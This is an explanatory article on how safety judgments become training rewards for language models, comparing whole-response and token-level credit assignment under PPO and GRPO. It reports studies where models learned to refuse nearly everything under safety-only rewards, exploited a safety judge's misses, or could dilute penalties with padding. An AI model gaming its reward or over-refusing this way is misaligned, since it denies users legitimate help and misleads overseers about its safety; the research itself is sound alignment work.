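# Credit assignment for harm in long generated responses: sequence-level and token-level safety rewards

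## How a safety judgment becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions in a long series led to a good or bad outcome. It comes up whenever developers train a language model to avoid harmful output. The model writes an answer of several hundred or several thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), a reviewer or classifier judges the answer unsafe, and the training algorithm has to convert that judgment into a small change in the model's weights. Developers can penalise every token equally, or they can try to find the harmful sentence or phrase and concentrate the penalty on it.

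A correct verdict on the whole answer moves the model in the right direction on average, but the signal is noisy because harmless sentences are penalized along with the harmful one. Scoring individual sentences or tokens removes much of this noise, but where those scores are wrong, they add bias and can let the model score better without becoming safer. The choice matters more for long outputs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts responses in early preference training at about 500 tokens, and those of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, at an average of about 23,000 on a hard mathematics competition.

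### Writing as a series of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent at each step observes a state, picks an action, moves to a new state, and sometimes receives a reward. Text generation fits this scheme naturally. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token.

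Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that appending a token, unlike taking an action in the usual robot or video game task, has only one possible result, so all the randomness comes from the policy. This makes it easier to look for the source of a harm, because a researcher can go back to any point in a response and sample new continuations (called rollouts) from there.

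Rewards are usually sparse, meaning that the reward $r_t$ is zero at every token except the last, which receives the score of the complete response. A safety score assigned this way is a sequence-level safety reward. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes this standard setup before departing from it.

The change to the weights follows the policy gradient. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write it as an average over sampled actions; for one response of $T$ tokens it comes to this sum:

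$$g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model assigns to token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. The gradient of that probability's logarithm, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, is the direction to shift the weights to make the token more likely after that text. The advantage, $A_t$, is a number that measures how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. The training software averages $g$ over a batch of responses and moves the weights a small step in the direction of that average.

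Each token contributes a direction to the weight update, and its advantage sets the sign and size of the step in that direction. A positive advantage makes the token more likely after the same text, and a negative one makes it less likely. A token with zero advantage contributes nothing, but its probability can still change because updates from other tokens change the same weights. A penalty lowers a token's probability without specifying a replacement, so the lost probability goes to the other tokens at that position, mostly to those that were already likely.

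The reward acts only as a multiplier, so it doesn't need to be differentiable, and a yes-or-no label from a classifier is enough. The judgment about harm affects the sum only through $A_t$, so every credit assignment scheme, coarse or fine, is a way of choosing the $T$ numbers $A_1, \ldots, A_T$.

The exact definition of the advantage is $A_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$. Here $Q$ is the average reward still to come if the model writes this token and then continues as usual. The value function, $V$, is the same average before the model has picked the token. Neither is known in practice. The simplest estimate of $Q$ is the reward actually received afterwards, which is right on average but, as Yang and colleagues note, has high variance, meaning that it differs widely from one sampled response to the next. Subtracting an estimate of $V$ reduces this variance.

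### Where the score comes from

No team can read every response in a training run, so a second model normally supplies the score. Often this is a reward model, a learned function that maps a prompt and a response to a number. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment from the Perspective of Reward Design*, describe the common recipe. Annotators compare two responses to a prompt, and training adjusts the score $h$ to raise the log-probability

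$$\log \sigma\big(h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two scores appears in the formula. A score of 2 therefore means little on its own, and this kind of training draws no line between safe and unsafe.

A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts, responses or partial responses as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Developers build guard models mainly to filter live traffic. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of guards with a third label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. One variant labels the complete response, and another labels each token as it is generated.

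The same report also tested the guard as a source of reward and found over-refusal, which means declining requests that the model could have answered safely. This problem has little to do with credit assignment, but it affects everything built on such labels. The team gave a small reasoning model a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for anything else. WildGuard, a separate guard model used as a check, then rated 100% of the model's responses safe, up from 59%. The refusal rate also rose, from 6.5% to 95.2%. Most of the test prompts were harmful (2,000, against 210 benign ones), so many of those refusals were presumably fine. But a refusal contains nothing harmful, so a reward for safety alone gives the model no reason to do anything else. When the team added a second reward model for helpfulness and an explicit penalty on refusing, 97.4% of responses were rated safe and the refusal rate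 was 6.2%.

The score can also be a probability instead of a hard label. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) used a safety judge's probability as the reward and found that rounding it to yes or no weakened the training. The probability reward also reduced helpfulness until the experimenters added a separate helpfulness term.

### PPO, GRPO and the penalty for drifting

Two algorithms dominate current practice, and they fill in the advantages very differently.

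Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the method of Schulman and colleagues. For language models it trains a value function next to the policy, usually a second network of similar size, which estimates the reward still to come from a partial response. A token's advantage builds on the quantity

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

that is, the reward at this token plus the change in the estimate from before the token to after it ($\gamma$ discounts later rewards and is commonly 1 for text). If the estimate drops sharply when the model writes a particular word, that word can get a negative advantage even though the reward itself arrives only at the end. PPO also limits the size of each update. It compares a token's current probability with the probability under the snapshot of the model that sampled the response, and once the ratio has moved outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2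 in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing. This is clipping.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, gives two reasons: the extra network takes a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token has a score. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments), scores each of them, and computes

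$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

for response $i$. Every token in that response gets this one number. Giving all tokens the same advantage is broadcasting, and it is noisy because sound and harmful tokens move together. The group has to disagree for any of this to work. As *VeriGate* (2026) points out, identical scores make every advantage zero. The Qwen Team, training with a related algorithm, accordingly threw out prompts for which all eight sampled responses were safe or all eight unsafe.

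Both methods usually carry a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Without one, a policy can learn to produce text that scores well but reads badly, so Wu and colleagues include the penalty to keep the output fluent. At each token, the penalty depends on the ratio between the token's probability under the current policy and its probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In a PPO pipeline, the trainer subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the token's reward, with $\beta$ setting the strength. The original GRPO instead adds a separate term to the loss. The reference model is different from the snapshot used for clipping, which the trainer refreshes during training. In PPO, the penalty gives every token a non-zero reward even when the safety reward is purely sequence-level, but it measures only drift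 and contains no information about harm.

### How finely to judge, how finely to reward

People tend to confuse two choices when they discuss "token-level safety". The judging grain is how finely a judge examines the text, and the reward grain is how finely the trainer distributes the resulting reward. A judge may examine a response sentence by sentence and still produce one number, which GRPO then broadcasts to all the tokens.

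In the Qwen experiment, the judgment was slightly finer than the reward. The guard judged the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes before its final answer) separately from the answer, but the reward was 1 only if both passed, so it didn't show which part had failed. The difference could be much larger with a guard from the company Astroware AI, described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026). At every token, this guard outputs the probability that the response so far is unsafe. A simple rule then calls the response unsafe if any one probability reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. The rule was designed for cutting off live responses, but a developer who used its verdict as a GRPO reward would reduce a judgment at every token to a single reward for the whole response. Conversely, PPO's value function can spread a single verdict unevenly over the tokens even though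 no one has marked where the harm is.

Four grains cover the methods in use, and each can describe either the judge or the reward:

| Grain | As a way of judging | As a way of rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | One label or score for the complete text | One number for the complete text |
| Trace against answer | One label for the reasoning trace, one for the final answer | One number for the trace's tokens, another for the answer's |
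| Sentence or span | A label for each sentence or marked stretch | A number for each sentence or stretch |
| Token | A label at every token | A number at every token |

*SentGuard* (2026) checks a response as it streams out, making its judgments at the sentence level. Wu and colleagues also assign rewards at the sentence level, placing each sentence's score on its last token. *TLCR* (2024) works at the token level, training a classifier to tell good tokens from bad ones and rescaling its confidence to a reward between −1 and 1. A streaming guard's score at token 500 applies to the first 500 tokens together, whereas a *TLCR* reward applies to a single token, given the tokens before it.

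A reward also affects tokens before the one where it is assigned, because a token's advantage depends on the rewards that come at or after it. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant of GRPO that scores each reasoning step and sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores of all steps that end at or after that token. A low score for one step therefore lowers the advantage of every token in that step and the steps before it, but not in later steps.

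### A case: one bad passage in a thousand tokens

Suppose a user asks which medicines to take for a bad cold, and the policy writes a 1,000-token answer. Tokens 301 to 340, a sentence or two, recommend combining two medicines that are dangerous together. The rest of the answer is sound. A pharmacist asked for a single verdict would call the answer unsafe, since a reader who follows it could be harmed. If asked to highlight the unsafe text, the same pharmacist would mark only those 40 tokens, which are 4% of the answer.

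The case is invented, and it differs from most of the material developers use to train guards. Lenin and colleagues counted 144,721 unsafe responses in the first of the two training sets for HaloGuard 2.0, and only 3,122 of them (2.2%) had any safe text before the harm began. They attribute this to generating the responses with a model whose safety training had been weakened, since such a model tends to comply with harmful requests from the start. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed model goes wrong halfway through an otherwise decent answer. The shortage of such examples did affect the guard, however. When they tested a guard trained on this kind of data with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It scored every token, but the scores depended mostly on the prompt.

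## One verdict for the whole response

Suppose the pharmacist judges the cold-medicine answer unsafe overall, and the trainer receives only that verdict, as a reward of 0. The 40 dangerous tokens are in the middle of the 1,000-token answer, but the trainer can't tell from the reward where they are. GRPO and PPO use that reward quite differently.

### Equal blame for every token

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the question about the cold, and one recommends the dangerous combination. The rewards are one 0 and seven 1s, with a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.33. GRPO therefore gives the unsafe answer an advantage of about −2.65 and each safe answer about +0.38. All 1,000 tokens of the unsafe answer get this −2.65 advantage, including those that advise rest and plenty of water.

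This does less damage than it seems to, because the safe answers probably contain the same advice. Their seven pushes of +0.38 add up to +2.65, which cancels the penalty on that advice, although the cancellation is exact only if the answers are equally long and the advice follows the same text in each. The dangerous recommendation occurs only in the unsafe answer, so nothing offsets its penalty.

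A single verdict can penalize harmless content by coincidence. If the unsafe answer is the only one that mentions honey for a sore throat, the mention of honey also gets the full −2.65. In other batches, honey will appear in safe answers and get small positive advantages. As long as mentioning honey has no effect on whether an answer is unsafe, these advantages cancel out in the long run, but they add noise until then.

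A short calculation gives the size of the noise. Write $g_t$ for the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ of token $t$, and assume that the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated and all have the same variance $\sigma^2$. If the trainer applies a penalty of −1 to a set $S$ of tokens, the variance of the resulting update is

$$\text{Var}\Big(-\sum_{t \in S} g_t\Big) = \sum_{t \in S} \text{Var}(g_t) = |S|\,\sigma^2$$

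The variance of the update is $1000\sigma^2$ when the whole response is penalised and $40\sigma^2$ when only the harmful passage is. The first is 25 times the second, so its typical random error is five times as large. Averaging over $N$ independent responses divides the variance by $N$, so a trainer who penalises whole responses needs 25 times as many to reach the same variance, for example 1,600 instead of 64.

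Neither assumption holds exactly. Much of any text is almost certain given what came before, like the second half of a long word, and the gradients for those tokens are close to zero. Most of the variance comes from less predictable tokens. If the gradients for the 40 harmful tokens have four times the variance of the others, the ratio drops to $(960 + 160)/160 = 7$. If they have a quarter of the variance, it rises to 97.

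The other assumption, that the tokens' gradients are uncorrelated, is more accurate than it looks. It holds under a constant penalty, because each token's gradient averages zero given the text before it. But the trainer penalises only answers that the judge called unsafe, and among those answers the gradients are correlated. For example, an answer that begins by listing six medicines has more chances to combine two of them later. Part of what the calculation counts as noise is therefore information about what led to the harm, and a penalty confined to the 40 tokens would lose it.

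The averaging also depends on correct verdicts. If the judge tends to mark down any answer that names a drug, the same error recurs in every batch, and training on more data reinforces it. Clipping and dividing by the standard deviation also shift the average somewhat, so GRPO in practice is only roughly unbiased even with a perfect judge.

### Blame on the tail in PPO

At each token, PPO computes $\delta_t$, the reward at that token plus the change in the value function's estimate. The advantage is a weighted sum of a token's own $\delta$ and all the later ones:

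$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^k \, \delta_{t+k}$$

The decay $\lambda$ controls how far back a surprise affects credit. Schulman and colleagues set it to 0.95 in their experiments on simulated robots and video games.

Now suppose the value function has learned nothing and returns the same number $c$ for every partial answer. With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward before the end, every $\delta$ is zero except the last, which equals $r - c$. Token $t$ then gets the advantage $0.95^{T-t}(r - c)$. The weight $0.95^{T-t}$ is 0.36 twenty tokens before the end and about 0.006 a hundred tokens before it. The dangerous passage lies at least 660 tokens before the end, where the weight is at most about $2 \times 10^{-15}$. The last 60 tokens receive 95% of the total penalty, and they probably contain advice to see a doctor if the cold lasts more than a week.

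The penalties on that closing advice are noise, like the penalty on honey, and they average out in the same way. The dangerous passage is the bigger problem because its share of the signal is practically zero in every batch, so averaging more batches doesn't recover it. The verdict on the whole answer is correct, but the way the algorithm spreads it over the answer makes the gradient badly biased.

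Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes the decay and gives every token $r - c$, which is broadcasting again. The alternative is to keep the decay and use a value function that has learned to predict the verdict. If its estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when the model names the second medicine, that token gets a $\delta$ of −0.8, which counts against it in full. A token 20 places earlier gets an advantage of about −0.29, and the tokens after the drop get very little. PPO can thus locate a harm from a single final verdict, but only as well as its value function can detect the harm as it appears in the text.

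### Long answers dilute the penalty

GRPO has a further quirk that matters for long outputs. As Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, write the objective, the trainer first averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group. Clipping aside, the weight on each token's gradient in response $i$ is therefore

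$$\frac{A_i}{G \, L_i}$$

where $A_i$ is the response's advantage, $G$ the group size and $L_i$ the number of tokens in the response. Because of the division by $L_i$, every response has the same total weight however long it is. The tokens of a long response have to share that weight.

Suppose two unsafe answers, one of 200 tokens and one of 2,000, contain the same 40-token harmful passage and each have an advantage of −1. The passage receives 20% of the penalty in the short answer and 2% in the long one. A policy can therefore weaken the penalty on a harmful instruction tenfold by surrounding it with pages of harmless text. Dividing by length also favours brief refusals. A 50-token refusal with a positive advantage is reinforced forty times as strongly per token as a careful 2,000-token answer with the same advantage.

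Two 2025 papers on training for mathematics propose corrections. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by length makes a model favour short answers when it is right and long ones when it is wrong. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by both length and standard deviation. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues sum the terms of all tokens in the group and divide by the total token count. With the two unsafe answers above, that divisor would be 2,200 for every token, so the harmful passage would get the same push in both.

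Either correction makes long responses dominate the update. A 2,000-token answer contributes ten times as much in total as a 200-token one, and most of its tokens are still harmless. Changing the divisor removes an advantage for long harmful responses, but it doesn't focus the penalty on the harmful tokens. In the 1,000-token medicine answer, the dangerous passage gets 4% of the penalty under all three rules.

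### When all the answers are equally bad

GRPO compares responses with each other, so it needs a group that contains both safe and unsafe ones. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt safely. If the responses are independent, the chance of a mixed group is, as Chen and colleagues write,

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all $G$ responses are safe and that all are unsafe. For a prompt that the model almost always answers harmfully, the result is small:

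| Chance of a safe answer | Mixed groups, 8 responses | Mixed groups, 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

When the model answers a prompt safely only 1% of the time, more than 90% of groups of eight give no training signal, and these are the prompts where the model most needs to change. Larger groups help, but computation grows in proportion to their size. The formula is symmetric, so a model that gives one unsafe answer in a hundred also produces mixed groups only 7.7% of the time. This is less alarming because the model is already nearly safe on such a prompt, but it means training is slow to remove rare mistakes like the medicine passage.

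Chen and colleagues ran plain GRPO with yes-or-no safety rewards on reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, using harmful prompts. In half of the groups of eight, every response was unsafe. *Jev-as-a-Reward* also used groups of eight in its experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model. With a yes-or-no reward, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight identical rewards. That figure includes groups in which every response was safe, presumably the majority, since the model refused most harmful requests from the start.

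The Qwen Team discarded uniform groups before training, while *DAPO* discards them during training and samples more prompts to replace them. Filtering saves computation, but it also removes the prompts on which the model is always unsafe.

A graded score is another way to break ties. When *Jev-as-a-Reward* used the judge's probability instead of its yes-or-no label, the share of groups without a signal fell from 92% to between 70% and 75%. Before training, the model complied with 28.7% of HarmBench's harmful requests. At the end of training, it complied with 4.0% and 15.3% in the two runs that used the probability, and with 16.3% and 16.7% in the two that used the label. These results support little beyond the direction of the effect, because there were only two runs per condition and the spread was large.

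Graded scores have their own weakness when every response in a group is unsafe. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the least harmful responses get positive advantages and the update makes them more likely. It then divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences. In the early Llama runs, rewards within a group that had a signal typically differed by about 0.06 when the reward was the probability and 0.41 when it was the label. After the division, both produce advantages of the same size, so a difference of a few hundredths, some of it probably judge error, counts as much as the difference between a refusal and a set of instructions.

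#### What plain GRPO did to four models

Chen and colleagues describe a second thing that can happen when the advantages vanish. Their objective includes a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping the policy's outputs varied, and a penalty for drifting from the reference model. If all the responses within reach are unsafe and score the same, only these two terms remain, and the best policy for them is

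$$\pi^*(y \mid q) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H}$$

where $q$ is the prompt, and $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the strengths of the drift penalty and the entropy bonus. They set both to 1, so $\alpha$ is one half. If the reference model gives two unsafe answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the optimum moves them to 0.67 and 0.33. The model becomes more inventive in its harmful answers and no safer. In their runs, the unsafe responses to hard prompts did grow more varied in meaning while the unsafe rate stayed high. The derivation needs the entropy bonus, which the original GRPO objective lacks, so it doesn't apply to every GRPO run.

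The main experiments used graded safety scores from a reward model. The average error in the table, where lower is better, combines the rate of harmful responses on three benchmarks with the rate of refusals on harmless prompts from a fourth, XSTest.

| Model | Before training | Plain GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58% | 24.94% | 1.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57% | 15.52% | 1.88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73% | 24.69% | 16.26% |
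| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.10% | 16.12% | 6.27% |

Plain GRPO improved three of the four models, two of them by a lot. On Qwen3-4B, the average got worse only because the harmful rate on one benchmark, StrongREJECT, rose from 8.31% to 31.95%. The rates on HarmBench and WildJailbreak fell by six and nine points. A uniform failure of the training signal would not produce this pattern, and the paper doesn't explain it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B improved a lot, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts also rose from 0.4% to 25.6%.

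The same paper proposes a fix called Beacon, which has four parts. A filter pairs the best response in a group with the worst, the second best with the second worst and so on, and keeps the 75% of pairs with the widest gaps in advantage. For harmful prompts, training adds an ordinary imitation term that raises the probability of each token in a prepared safe response. For benign prompts, the reward is the smaller of the safety score and the average of safety, usefulness and honesty, so a safe but useless answer scores poorly. A penalty also keeps the model close to its old behaviour on benign prompts.

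The imitation term addresses the missing contrast most directly, because it works even if the model never produces a safe response on its own. On Qwen3-8B, adding it to the filter raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts during training from 24% to 50%, and cut the average error from 5.16% to 2.36%. Even without imitation, the other three parts together also raised the share to 50%, with an average error of 4.68%. Three published remedies for vanishing advantages, none of which gives the model safe examples, all did slightly worse than plain GRPO.

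Much of the gain may not need reinforcement learning. Beacon takes its safe responses from the data of *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). Lee and colleagues put an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful prompt, had the model itself write a response, kept the responses that a guard model passed, and trained the model to imitate them without the instruction. That alone lowered the error on Qwen3-8B to 4.50%, much nearer to Beacon than to plain GRPO. They also compared their method directly with GRPO on the small Qwen3-0.6B. GRPO with a guard's score as reward lowered the average error from 48.2% to 37.0% in 21.3 hours of training. Imitation lowered it to 29.7% in about three hours, though GRPO kept slightly better scores in mathematics and science. Training with a reward can only reinforce responses that the model already writes, and the model may write no safe responses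 to the worst prompts.

### Refusing everything

Even with a mixed group and a perfect judge, the model can raise a whole-response safety reward without becoming more useful. The clearest example is the Qwen Team's safety-only reward, which trained a reasoning model to refuse almost everything. When the model answered directly, without writing out its reasoning first, it refused 96.6% of the test prompts. A large Qwen model serving as an independent judge rated 99.7% of the responses safe, both with and without written reasoning.

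A token-level safety reward would not have prevented this slide toward refusal, because a refusal contains no harmful tokens to mark. But broadcasting one verdict to every token probably makes the slide easier. A refusal is usually settled in its first few words, and rewarding every later token reinforces the same short, repetitive text.

The team's remedy was a hybrid reward. With $W(x,y)$ for the helpfulness model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the formula in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is

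$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, W(x,y)) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, W(x,y)) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ W(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Because of the minimum, an unsafe answer scores −10 or less, however helpful it is. A refusal scores at most −5, so the model still does better to refuse than to give a polished harmful answer, but it does best with an answer that is safe and helpful. For a harmful prompt, that answer might explain the risks or offer something related and legal.

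The hybrid reward kept refusals low in both modes (5.3% without written reasoning), but the estimate of safety depends heavily on the judge. WildGuard rated 97.4% of the reasoning model's responses safe, while the large Qwen judge rated 83.4% safe, up from 43.8% before training. By the stricter count, one response in six was still unsafe, so giving up blanket refusal lowered the safety rate by 16 points. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 13.7% to 16.6%, while its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%. The published refusal rate combines harmful and benign test prompts, so it is hard to tell how many of the remaining refusals were mistakes.

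Penalizing refusals does not guarantee less over-refusal either. The *Jev-as-a-Reward* runs rewarded the model for not refusing benign and borderline prompts. Llama became less likely to refuse prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal, but under the same reward Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate there rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Older safety training taught the model to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent, whereas this reward is based on the response. It is the product of two scores. One measures how well the response follows the safety policy, with larger deductions for more serious violations. The other measures helpfulness, with partial credit for a refusal that gives a reason and offers a safe alternative.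 For example, using invented numbers, an answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.3 would earn 0.27, a refusal with a reason and an alternative (0.5 and 1) would earn 0.5, and a bare refusal (0.1 and 1) would earn 0.1.

Grading by severity suits GRPO because it can steer the model away from the worst responses even in a group where every response breaks the rules. The paper reports, based on the company's own measurements, that the method made the models safer on questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses, reduced the severity of the remaining failures, and made the answers more helpful. However, the reward is still one number for the whole response. The medicine answer might get 0.3 instead of 0, but its 960 harmless tokens would still be penalized along with the harmful ones.

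#### Harm that the judge misses

Blanket refusal exploits a gap in what the reward measures, but a policy can also exploit the judge's mistakes. Jev, the commercial safety judge in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that humans had labelled harmful, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. When such a miss occurs in a mixed group, broadcasting rewards every token of the response, including the harmful ones.

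To see whether training pushes a model towards these misses, the experimenters had a second guard re-score the training responses and tracked the share of responses to harmful prompts that it called harmful but Jev confidently passed. This share fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. It rose in both runs that used Jev's yes-or-no label, from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7%, even though the models complied with fewer harmful requests on HarmBench, the standard benchmark.

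The absolute figures are probably too high. Two human annotators labeled a sample from the probability runs. Of the responses that the second guard had flagged and Jev had passed, they judged only 13.3% harmful in their final labels. The annotators also agreed poorly with each other, so people can't reliably classify many of these responses either.

*VeriGate* describes whole-response rewards as reliable and hard to exploit when the verifier is trustworthy, in contrast to learned scores for single steps. This standard argument is fair for mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. No such program exists for safety, so the whole-response judge is also a learned model with blind spots, and its advantage over a step-level judge is a matter of degree.

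### Are sparse rewards inherently worse?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that feedback on every step does not generally make learning fundamentally easier than one verdict at the end, contrary to what many researchers assume. Their main theorem is that learning from final totals needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step-by-step rewards. The extra data needed therefore grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of steps, rather than doubling with every step.

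The proof works by recovering the missing step rewards. Suppose that a fixed dataset contains $n$ responses of $H$ steps, each with only a total score. The learner searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards, added up over each response, best match the totals. It then fills in the step rewards and runs an ordinary algorithm on the completed data. With enough cold-medicine answers, for example, the low totals will coincide with the sentence that combines the two drugs and not with the sentences about honey, and the fitted function will put the blame on the right sentence. For any policy $\pi$, the gap between its true average reward $J(\pi)$ and the average under the fitted rewards is, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, at most

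$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}}{n}}$$

The coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the new policy takes that action in that state and how often the old policy did so while producing the data. If the new policy often writes things that are rare in the data, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

The result rests on several assumptions:

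- The learner works from a fixed dataset.
- The data cover what the new policy will do.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The total is the sum of the step rewards.

Each of these fits safety training imperfectly. GRPO and PPO don't use a fixed dataset, since the policy writes new responses as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies that setting and gives an algorithm that explores efficiently from final scores alone under certain conditions. It also gives a case that can be learned efficiently with step rewards but not without them.

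In text generation, the state is everything written so far, so the last state and action together make up the complete response. The coverage coefficient therefore compares the probabilities of entire responses, which can differ by a factor that grows exponentially with length. Step-by-step rewards have the same problem, so the comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds, but the problem weakens the claim that either needs only a moderate amount of data.

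The sum assumption often doesn't fit safety verdicts, because a response is usually judged safe only if every part of it is safe. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) analyses both kinds of objective. When the total is a sum over $H$ steps, Ren and Xie find that learning from one label per response is worse by a factor of $H$ than learning from labels at every step, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor. When the total is a product, so that one failed step brings it to zero, a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ responses, or about a million for 20 steps, even if the data cover every state and action well.

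Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each with one right and one wrong choice, and the data come from choosing by coin flip. A complete success then turns up on average once in $2^H$ attempts. All the other attempts score zero, whether one step failed or all of them did. GRPO has the same problem on a small scale when every response in a group is unsafe.

Ren and Xie do not discuss safety, where whether the bad case applies depends on how the model fails. Let $h_t$ be 1 if part $t$ of a response is harmful and 0 otherwise. The verdict is the product of the terms $(1 - h_t)$. If at most one part is harmful, this product equals the sum $1 - \sum_t h_t$, so the favourable theorem is the relevant one for a mostly sound model with an occasional bad passage, as in the medicine example. If a model complies with a harmful request throughout its response, the product stays at zero while any part remains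 harmful, and a single verdict gives very little information until nearly all the parts have improved.

The theory is also consistent with the 25-fold noise in the medicine calculation. Jia and colleagues study how much an ideal learner could learn from a dataset of final verdicts by comparing thousands of responses to work out which parts caused the low scores. GRPO doesn't identify those parts. It multiplies each response's gradient by one number, so it can waste information that the verdicts contain. Jia and colleagues similarly suggest that any gap between the two kinds of feedback in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

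## Which part of a response is to blame for harm

The part of a response that "caused" a low score can mean either the text that a reader should not have seen or the point where the response became likely to go wrong. The pharmacist who highlights 40 tokens of the cold-medicine answer is marking the harmful text. The point where the answer became likely to go wrong can come much earlier, in a sentence with nothing dangerous in it.

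### Location and causal contribution

To make the second idea exact, let $V(s_t)$ now stand for expected harm instead of expected reward. It is the probability that the response turns out harmful if the policy continues from the text $s_t$ in its usual way. The causal contribution of token $a_t$ is the change in expected harm when the policy adds it:

$$\Delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose a user asks how to open the lock on a neighbour's door. Seven times in eight the policy refuses, and no harm follows. One time in eight it begins "Of course, I can walk you through that", and 80% of the responses with this opening go on to give usable instructions. Expected harm before the first word is therefore $0.8/8 = 0.1$. One of the bad responses might run as follows, with the contributions of the tokens in each sentence added together:

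| Sentence | Harmful content | Expected harm afterwards | Causal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable opening | No | 0.80 | +0.70 |
| Remark that it takes patience | No | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| Instructions for the lock | Yes | 1.00 | +0.15 |
| Friendly closing line | No | 1.00 | 0 |

A penalty assigned by location falls entirely on the instructions, while one assigned by causal contribution puts 78% of the blame on the opening and 17% on the instructions. The contributions add up to 0.9, the final verdict of 1 minus the 0.1 expected at the start. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, calls $\Delta_t$ the harm innovation and shows that this equality always holds because the intermediate values cancel.

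Young also derives the exact gradient of expected harm. It has one term for each position, and the term depends only on how the choice of token there changes expected harm. A trainer who knew $V$ could multiply each token's gradient by that token's contribution and get an unbiased update with much less noise. If the gradients of the four sentences are uncorrelated and have equal variance, broadcasting 0.9 to all four gives a variance of $4 \times 0.9^2 = 3.24$ units, while using the separate contributions gives $0.70^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 0.52$, about a sixth as much.

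Updating only the instruction tokens biases the update because it leaves out the opening, where most of the exact gradient lies. A trainer can still use the location of the harm without this bias by giving the instructions a reward of −1 and updating every token with an advantage that includes later rewards. The opening then gets an advantage of −0.7 because it makes the penalty more likely. Location is used only to define the reward, which is then credited to tokens according to their causal contribution.

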